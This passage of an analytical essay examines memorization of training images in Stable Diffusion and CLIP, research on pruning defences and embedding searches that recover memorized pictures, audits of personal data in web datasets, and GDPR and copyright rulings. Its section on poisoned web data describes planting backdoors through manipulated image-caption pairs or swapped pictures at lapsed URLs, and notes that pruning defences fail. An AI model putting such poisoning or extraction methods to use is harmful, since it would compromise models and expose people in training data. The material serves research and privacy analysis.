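For exact copies, a median of four neurons remained. Switching them off reduced the similarity between the generated and original pictures from 0.83 to 0.09, on a copy-detection scale where 1 is a perfect match. Switching off the same number of random neurons left the similarity at 0.80. For 28 captions a single neuron was enough, and two neurons together accounted for 17 percent of the exact copies. Image quality hardly changed even with 750 neurons switched off.

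Hintersdorf and colleagues concluded that developers could remove these neurons before release, "effectively mitigating memorization permanently", and would then need no other safeguards against copying. They also mentioned that the neurons only trigger the copying, while other parts of the network carry it out, a qualification that turned out to be very important.

### Finding the pictures again

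Two years later, much of the same team showed that the pictures were still in the model. In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026) looked for inputs other than the original caption that would reproduce them. They adjusted the embedding that the generator receives, without using words. Each step changed the numbers slightly so that the model removed noise in the direction of the known picture. They took 50 steps per picture and counted a picture as memorized if at least one of ten attempts produced a close copy. They also tested Wanda, another method that removes a small share of the weights.

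| Close copies of memorized pictures | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| After NeMo, original captions | 20% | 6% |
| After NeMo, adjusted embeddings | 99% | 100% |
| After Wanda, original captions | 0% | 0% |
| After Wanda, adjusted embeddings | 72% | 53% |
| After retraining all weights, adjusted embeddings | 2% | 6% |

An embedding contains thousands of numbers, so with enough adjustment it could describe the picture itself, and the model would draw something it had never memorized. Kowalczuk and colleagues tested this by running the same 50 steps on training pictures that the model had not memorized. The average similarity rose from 0.17 to 0.48, well below the 0.7 they required for a copy, and the success rate was 0 percent according to their table and 2 percent according to their text. Reliably reproducing an arbitrary picture took more than 500 steps, whereas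 a single step brought back 73 percent of the memorized pictures after NeMo. The control is convincing, though it also shows that whether a picture counts as "memorized" depends on how much adjustment the embedding needs before the model reproduces it.

The fix that worked retrains all of the model's weights. The developer repeatedly searches for embeddings that make the model reproduce a picture, then trains it to respond to them with a similar but not identical image. The developer also trains it on ordinary LAION pairs to preserve quality. After five passes, only one heavily duplicated picture could still be recovered from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and a standard measure of image quality improved slightly. Retraining only a small set of added weights failed, as did two methods for removing whole concepts, which left 97 to 98 percent of the pictures recoverable.

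The 2 percent figure comes from the same kind of search the model was trained against, so a different search might find more. The developer also needs to know which pictures the model has memorized. Other researchers had already published a list for Stable Diffusion 1.4. In 2024, Hintersdorf and colleagues looked for properly memorized prompts in Stable Diffusion 2 and found none, yet the 2026 experiment used memorized pictures from version 2.0. A failed search for memorized pictures is therefore weak evidence that a model has none.

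### Where a memorized picture is stored

Kowalczuk and colleagues argue that no small group of neurons or weights stores a memorized picture. Starting from 100 random embeddings, they found 100 different inputs that all produced the same memorized picture. The model's internal activity differed about as much between these inputs as between captions for different pictures, and NeMo and Wanda selected different weights to remove depending on the input.

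Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*. An attention head is a unit that determines which parts of the prompt influence which parts of the image. With memorized prompts, a few heads in the early layers responded unusually strongly to the text. Suppressing the three strongest heads in a layer greatly reduced copying, while suppressing the three weakest had almost no effect.

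*Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026) attributes memorization to the text input instead. Stable Diffusion 1.4 always takes 77 embeddings and fills the empty places after a short prompt with repeats of an end-of-text marker. CLIP's training makes the embedding at that marker summarize the whole caption, so a short prompt supplies the summary dozens of times. The model still drew much the same picture when Kim and No blanked out the embeddings of the actual words, but the picture degraded badly when they kept only those embeddings. Version 2.1 fills the empty places differently and makes far fewer exact copies, but its developers had also removed more duplicates from the training data, so the comparison does not prove that the padding was responsible.

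I think these results are more consistent than their titles suggest. The findings on attention heads and padding explain how a caption makes the model reproduce a picture, and blocking that route stops the caption from working. They do not show that the picture is stored there, and *Finding Dori* reached it by other routes using adjusted embeddings. For someone who wants their photograph out of the model, only results that test whether it can still be reached by any route matter.

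A model that never copies its training images can still process them differently from other images. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, found that several diffusion models removed noise better from their training images than from images outside the training set. The gap grew with longer training and larger models and shrank with larger datasets. The experiments used smaller image generators, not Stable Diffusion, but a developer who has stopped a model from copying an image should not assume that the image no longer influences the model.

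### Models that anyone can download

A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter prompts, block outputs or replace the model. Once it publishes the weights, it cannot recall the copies, so someone who wants the memorized pictures can keep using the old version. The fixes by Lian and colleagues and by Kim and No operate while the model is running, so a user with a local copy can leave them out. Only a change to the weights made before release reaches every user, which is why the failure of NeMo matters most for open-weight models.

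The search in *Finding Dori* requires the picture being recovered, so a stranger cannot use it to discover unknown photographs. The practical danger is therefore smaller than a reader might infer from the 99 percent figure. But a person who has the picture could share the adjusted embedding, and others could then generate the picture from the public model without having seen it. The result also bears on whether a model still contains the picture, which matters to the legal question of erasure.

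Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting (2023), in *Balancing Transparency and Risk*, had already warned that a model can leak information long after the original website has deleted it. They also wrote that users struggle to detect backdoors, because an altered model works normally until the trigger appears, and that even inspecting the training data could not guarantee that a model has none. They still favoured publishing models. For large language models and image generators in particular, they "firmly believe that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks", because outsiders can inspect the models, find faults and build on them.

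Their later work supports part of that argument. Because Stable Diffusion's weights were public, they could discover that NeMo had failed. Nobody outside the company could have run that search on a closed model. But the people in the training pictures carry much of the privacy risk, and the 2023 overview does not weigh that risk against the benefits to researchers and developers.

### Poisoned web data

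An attacker can tamper with a model without supplying it, by putting manipulated pictures or captions on the web and waiting for a developer to train on them. This is called *data poisoning*. Hintersdorf and colleagues write that for many applications an attacker needs to manipulate less than 10 percent of the data. That figure is little help for web-scale training, since 10 percent of LAION-5B would be 585 million entries. Earlier work by Nicholas Carlini and Andreas Terzis is more relevant. Struppek and colleagues cite it as showing that poisoned image-text pairs can plant backdoors in models like CLIP. Poisoning can also make a model more vulnerable to privacy attacks, as Hintersdorf and colleagues note, citing work by Florian Tramèr and others.

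A list of web addresses is especially exposed because the pictures at those addresses can change after publication. LAION's builders checked each picture against its caption once, when they made the list. A website's owner can later put a different picture at the same address, and so can anyone who buys the domain name after it lapses. A developer who then downloads the data gets the new picture with the old caption and similarity score. Two developers using the same list in different years may therefore train on different data, and inspecting one copy does not clear the other. Checking each download against a digital fingerprint of the original file would detect the swap, but it would also reject harmless changes, such as resizing.

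Finding a backdoor after training is harder. Struppek and colleagues noted that most defences were designed for image classifiers, and left open whether those for language models would work on image generators. A scan for unusual characters would miss triggers made of ordinary words. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) tested removal on small language models with backdoors. Several methods that prune neurons or weights failed completely, often leaving 100 percent of the memorized text recoverable. The paper's own method kept working, but it acts while the model is running, so anyone with a copy of the weights could switch it off.

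## What dataset inspections and legal decisions add

When a training dataset is public, researchers can look for people in the data itself instead of querying or altering a model. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* for DataComp CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion captioned web pictures released in 2023. Its makers built it from Common Crawl's archives, as LAION had done, and say it overlaps substantially with LAION-5B. As a privacy measure that LAION-5B lacked, CommonPool's download program blurs faces by default, though users can switch this off.

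### What an audit of CommonPool found

In April 2025 Hong and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1 percent of the list, or 12.8 million pairs. They used software to read the text inside pictures and flag possible names, addresses and identity numbers. The software made many mistakes, so they checked flagged items by hand before counting them.

The researchers searched for résumés by keyword and found 3,770 matches, of which 3,634 images could still be downloaded. Of those images, 805 were legible résumés or cover letters that did not look fake. For 168 of these, the researchers found an online profile or news article about a person of the same name that matched on at least three details, such as job title, city or graduation year.

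| What they looked for | Sample | Found | Estimate for all of CommonPool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Résumés of people with an online presence | 12.8 million pairs | 168 | 136,000 to 200,000 |
| Pictures with human faces that the blurring tool missed entirely | 100,000 pairs | 854 | 100 to 119 million |
| A full name together with sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity | 12.8 million pairs | 142 | – |

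For the faces, they ran Amazon's face detector on 100,000 random pairs. It found faces in 1,445 pictures where CommonPool's own tool had found none, and a check by hand confirmed 854 as real human faces. Scaled up, that is

$$\frac{854}{100{,}000}\times 12.8\ \text{billion}\approx 109\ \text{million}$$

Most of these faces are tiny and would be hard to recognize. Still, 52 of the 854 pictures came with a name and 48 showed young children.

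The estimates are probably too low, because the text searches focused on English, both face detectors miss faces, and a fifth of the links no longer worked. But they count pictures rather than people, and 20 of the 168 résumés had duplicates on image-hosting sites, so Hong and colleagues overstate what the estimate shows when they refer to "136,000 individuals' resumes" in their legal analysis.

Some individual examples are more troubling than the totals. The sample contained images of passports, driving licences and credit cards with their security codes. One picture showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, and its caption gave the child's full name and condition. Some résumés gave the applicant's home address, disabilities or children's birth dates.

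Hintersdorf's group tested identity inference only on public figures, whereas the audit found private individuals and the exact picture, caption and website in each case. The audit cannot show which companies trained on the data or what their models retained, and Hong and colleagues accept that a model will not necessarily leak the personal information in its training data. Testing a model can provide evidence of leakage even when the developer keeps the data secret, but the tester has to know whom to look for.

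The two kinds of evidence are most useful together. Webster and Furon recovered names from models trained on DataComp, but those models seem to have relied mostly on hair, clothing or surroundings. The faces that the blurring tool missed, though they seem an obvious explanation, therefore probably contributed little, and a better face detector might not solve the problem.

### Earlier findings in LAION-5B and LAION's response

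People had found sensitive material in LAION-5B before this audit, including one person who found their own medical records. In 2024, Human Rights Watch reported finding 170 photographs of Brazilian children and then 190 of Australian children. LAION had already withdrawn the dataset in December 2023, after the Stanford researcher David Thiel found links to child sexual abuse material. In August 2024 it released Re-LAION-5B, a version with the detected links to such material removed.

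When the person with the medical records asked for their removal, a LAION author replied that the hosting website was responsible because the dataset's makers "are not hosting any of these images". LAION does, however, accept requests to remove copyrighted or personal material from its list, through an email address in its published notice about data processing. Hong and colleagues cite this notice as an example of the public notice that the GDPR requires when a controller cannot inform everyone individually.

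Its advice to have the picture deleted at the source is less effective than it sounds. In the CommonPool sample, 21.4 percent of the picture addresses failed, but the captions stayed in the table, so a deleted photograph can leave behind its address and the name of the person in it. The picture may also exist elsewhere. Hong and colleagues traced a document with a US social security number to a social media account, but CommonPool had picked up a copy on another site, and deleting the original post would have left that copy online.

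### When a trained model counts as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so a developer whose model is anonymous has nothing in the weights to disclose or erase. Ireland's privacy regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, whether models trained on personal data are always anonymous. The board answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that they are not, because personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that regulators have to assess each model separately.

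Under the board's test, a model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely, for every person whose data the developer used, that someone could extract data about that person directly from the model or obtain it through queries, even by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking account of cost, time and available technology. A public model may need tougher testing than one that only employees can reach, because an unknown number of people can attack it with unknown methods. A model designed to give out personal data it was trained on, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, cannot be anonymous.

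The EDPB lists membership inference, reconstruction and the regurgitation of training data among the attacks a developer might test for. Passing such tests is evidence only that a model resists those attacks. NeMo, for example, blocked most of the original captions but not adjusted embeddings.

The developer also has to document its case. If a regulator cannot confirm that the developer took effective measures, the regulator can conclude that the developer failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. Identity inference may therefore be more useful to a regulator than to a claimant in court, who has to prove that the developer used their pictures. A regulator can use a positive result to challenge a claim of anonymity, and the developer then has to respond.

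The board's footnotes on extraction and inference attacks list more than a dozen works, none by Hintersdorf. One is a paper by Zhang and colleagues, who argue that membership inference cannot prove that a developer used someone's data. The board cites it among works on inferring information from models and does not discuss that argument.

If a developer trained a model unlawfully, regulators can fine it, restrict the processing or order it to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. Where partial erasure is impossible, they can order deletion of the whole dataset or of the model itself, if that is proportionate. They may consider whether retraining would be enough. What happens to the model afterwards depends on whether it still holds personal data:

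- If it does and the same company keeps using it, the unlawful training counts against the company when it relies on legitimate interests.
- If another company deploys it, regulators should ask whether that company checked where the model and its data came from.
- If the model really is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, and the unlawful training does not affect later use.

The last rule gives a developer with a weak legal basis for its training data a strong reason to claim anonymity.

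The opinion does not analyse Article 9, on sensitive data, but the board cites a 2023 ruling on it by the EU's Court of Justice. Under that ruling, if a controller collects sensitive and ordinary data in bulk and cannot separate them when collecting them, the ban on processing sensitive data covers the whole set as soon as it contains one sensitive item to which no exception applies. On that reading, the 142 captions that Hong and colleagues found could bring the whole dataset under the ban. A dataset builder would presumably reply that it can filter such items out.

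Hong and colleagues note that Clearview AI, an American company, received multimillion-dollar fines for violating data protection laws after it built a face recognition database from photographs scraped from social media. Clearview's product is designed to identify people, so the case is an imperfect guide to how regulators would treat a general-purpose image model.

### The Hamburg authority's view

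In July 2024, five months before the EDPB's opinion, Hamburg's data protection commissioner published a discussion paper that took almost the opposite position on large language models. The commissioner reasoned that these models do not store personal data, because training breaks text into fragments and keeps only statistical relationships between them. On this view, people could exercise their rights over a system's inputs and outputs but not over the model itself, and unlawful training would not make later use of the model unlawful.

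The Hamburg commissioner's position, if treated as a general rule, is hard to reconcile with the EDPB's case-by-case test. It is still relevant because LAION is based in Hamburg, as heise online's *AI Training* notes, so the commissioner would normally be its regulator. The commissioner's paper does not cover image models.

### Applying both views to CLIP and Stable Diffusion

Neither document discusses CLIP or Stable Diffusion, so applying them to Hintersdorf's results is a matter of interpretation.

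For a well-known person, the link between name and face in CLIP probably fails the EDPB's test. Webster and Furon's method of naming people needs only a photograph and a long list of names. It takes little computation, and anyone can download a suitable model. CLIP's scores connect the face to a name, and the EDPB expressly counts personal data that someone infers from statistical relationships in a model. This answers the objection a developer could raise, that the tester supplies both the face and the names while CLIP returns only scores.

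The evidence is weaker for people with one or two captioned pictures online, because identity inference usually fails to detect them. That does not make the model anonymous, because the test for anonymity has to hold for every person in the data.

Under the Hamburg view, a developer could argue that CLIP also breaks names into fragments and keeps only numerical relationships. A name in the output would then be personal data, and the person could object to that output but could not demand a change to the weights. This reasoning fits a memorized photograph less well because Stable Diffusion can reproduce the whole picture, not just a plausible combination of fragments.

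Pruning does not automatically solve this. After pruning with NeMo, some of the original captions still produced copies. Those captions are public, so if such a picture shows an identifiable person, the model is hardly anonymous. The case is less clear for Wanda, the other pruning method, because only adjusted embeddings still produced copies. Finding them requires the picture itself, so a developer could argue that the searcher learns nothing new and that this is not a means anyone is reasonably likely to use. But people can share the embeddings they find. For an open-weight model, this counterargument seems stronger, though a regulator could reasonably disagree.

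### Copyright rulings on weights and datasets

Courts have considered whether a model's weights contain copies of its training data, but under copyright law rather than privacy law. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a Munich court found in November 2025 that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics and could reproduce them. Freshfields' *AI training copyright part 2 text and data mining under court scrutiny* mentions criticism that this first-instance court took a shortcut to hold OpenAI liable. In the same month, the High Court in London reached nearly the opposite result in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, holding that Stable Diffusion's weights do not store Getty's pictures and are not an infringing copy. It later gave Getty permission to appeal.

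In *Kneschke v LAION*, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for downloading one of his pictures while building its dataset. Hamburg's higher regional court ruled for LAION in December 2025. According to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*, the court accepted that LAION could rely on the copyright exception for text and data mining as a non-commercial research association. CEPIC's *German federal court to hear landmark AI training copyright case* reports that the exception applied even though commercial developers can also use the dataset.

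Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's appeal on 3 September 2026. The presiding judge confirmed that the download was a copy but left open whether the law allowed it, according to AFP's *Datensatz für KI-Training* (2026). The court may have to refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice before it rules. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date of the German court's decision.

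None of these cases settles the privacy question, because personal data need not be a copy of anything. CLIP's link between a name and a face is information about a person even though it reproduces no photograph. A memorized picture of a phone case may raise a copyright problem without affecting anyone's privacy. The downloading at issue in the Kneschke case still matters for privacy disputes because it also counts as processing under the GDPR's broad definition.

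### Erasing someone from the list, the copies and the weights

LAION can easily delete a row from its list once it knows which one, but finding every row about a person is harder. A caption search misses pictures whose captions don't name the person. The public website for searching LAION-5B is no longer accessible, although Hong and colleagues note that anyone with the technical skill can still run its code.

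Some GDPR provisions favour the dataset's makers here:

- Article 11 says that a controller need not collect extra information just to identify people. If it can show that it cannot identify the person making a request, the rights of access and erasure do not apply unless that person supplies information that makes identification possible. A web address or a photograph should often be enough, so in practice the article leaves the searching to the person affected.
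- The research exception to erasure, in Article 17(3), is a weak defence for keeping one row out of 5.85 billion, especially since LAION has already deleted links and republished the dataset. It would carry more weight against an order to delete a whole research model.
- Article 89 requires safeguards for research data and lets national law restrict some rights, including access, but it does not list erasure among them. Germany's data protection act removes the right of access where research needs the data and answering would take disproportionate effort.

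LAION's success in the Hamburg copyright case may help it argue that it does research, but the GDPR's conditions are separate.

Getting personal data removed from copies that developers have already downloaded is even harder. Each developer is normally a separate controller, so the person has to contact each one, usually without knowing who the developers are. A corrected list helps only if developers download it or apply the deletions to their own copies. Hong and colleagues argue that a company would legally have to attempt a search if someone made a specific request, but they consider individual rights "nearly impossible to operationalize" at this scale. They describe a real request about the medical records, which ended with LAION referring the person to the hosting website.

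A request to erase data from a model's weights depends first on whether the model is anonymous. If it is not, the EDPB accepts that people can seek erasure of unlawfully processed data, but it does not explain how to remove one person from a trained model. It suggests that developers let people report memorized data, with instructions for reproducing it, so that the developers can try unlearning methods. The result of an identity inference test could serve as such a report for CLIP.

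The board also lists techniques that "remove or suppress" personal data after training among the measures that go beyond what the law requires and can help a developer justify its processing. This does not mean it accepts suppression as erasure. Hintersdorf's backdoor defence only redirects a name, so on its own it looks more like suppression. The full retraining in *Finding Dori* is a better candidate for erasure, though a few pictures remained recoverable. Neither method affects copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

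### The Digital Omnibus

These rules may soon change. The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would treat information as personal data only for organizations that can identify the person. It would also state explicitly that developers can rely on legitimate interests to train AI. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected that the new definition was narrower than the case law and might encourage companies to look for loopholes.

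That definition would have suited the makers of web datasets, because an organization that holds only links and captions, or only weights, could argue that it cannot identify a stranger in a photograph, even if others can. On 21 October 2026, the EU's member states agreed to keep the existing definition while making AI training easier, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, describes their position as opening personal data to AI training at the expense of privacy. The campaign group noyb called it "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026).

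The member states still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, where members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. In mid-November 2026, the *Digitaler Omnibus* page of the news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR changes as planned. The Parliament voted in June 2026 on a separate part of the package, as it announced in *AI Act* (2026), so the existing GDPR still applies in December 2026.

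If the training provision passes, people will find it harder to demand erasure by arguing that a developer had no legal basis for using their pictures. Under the current rules, a successful objection to the processing would remain a separate ground for erasure.
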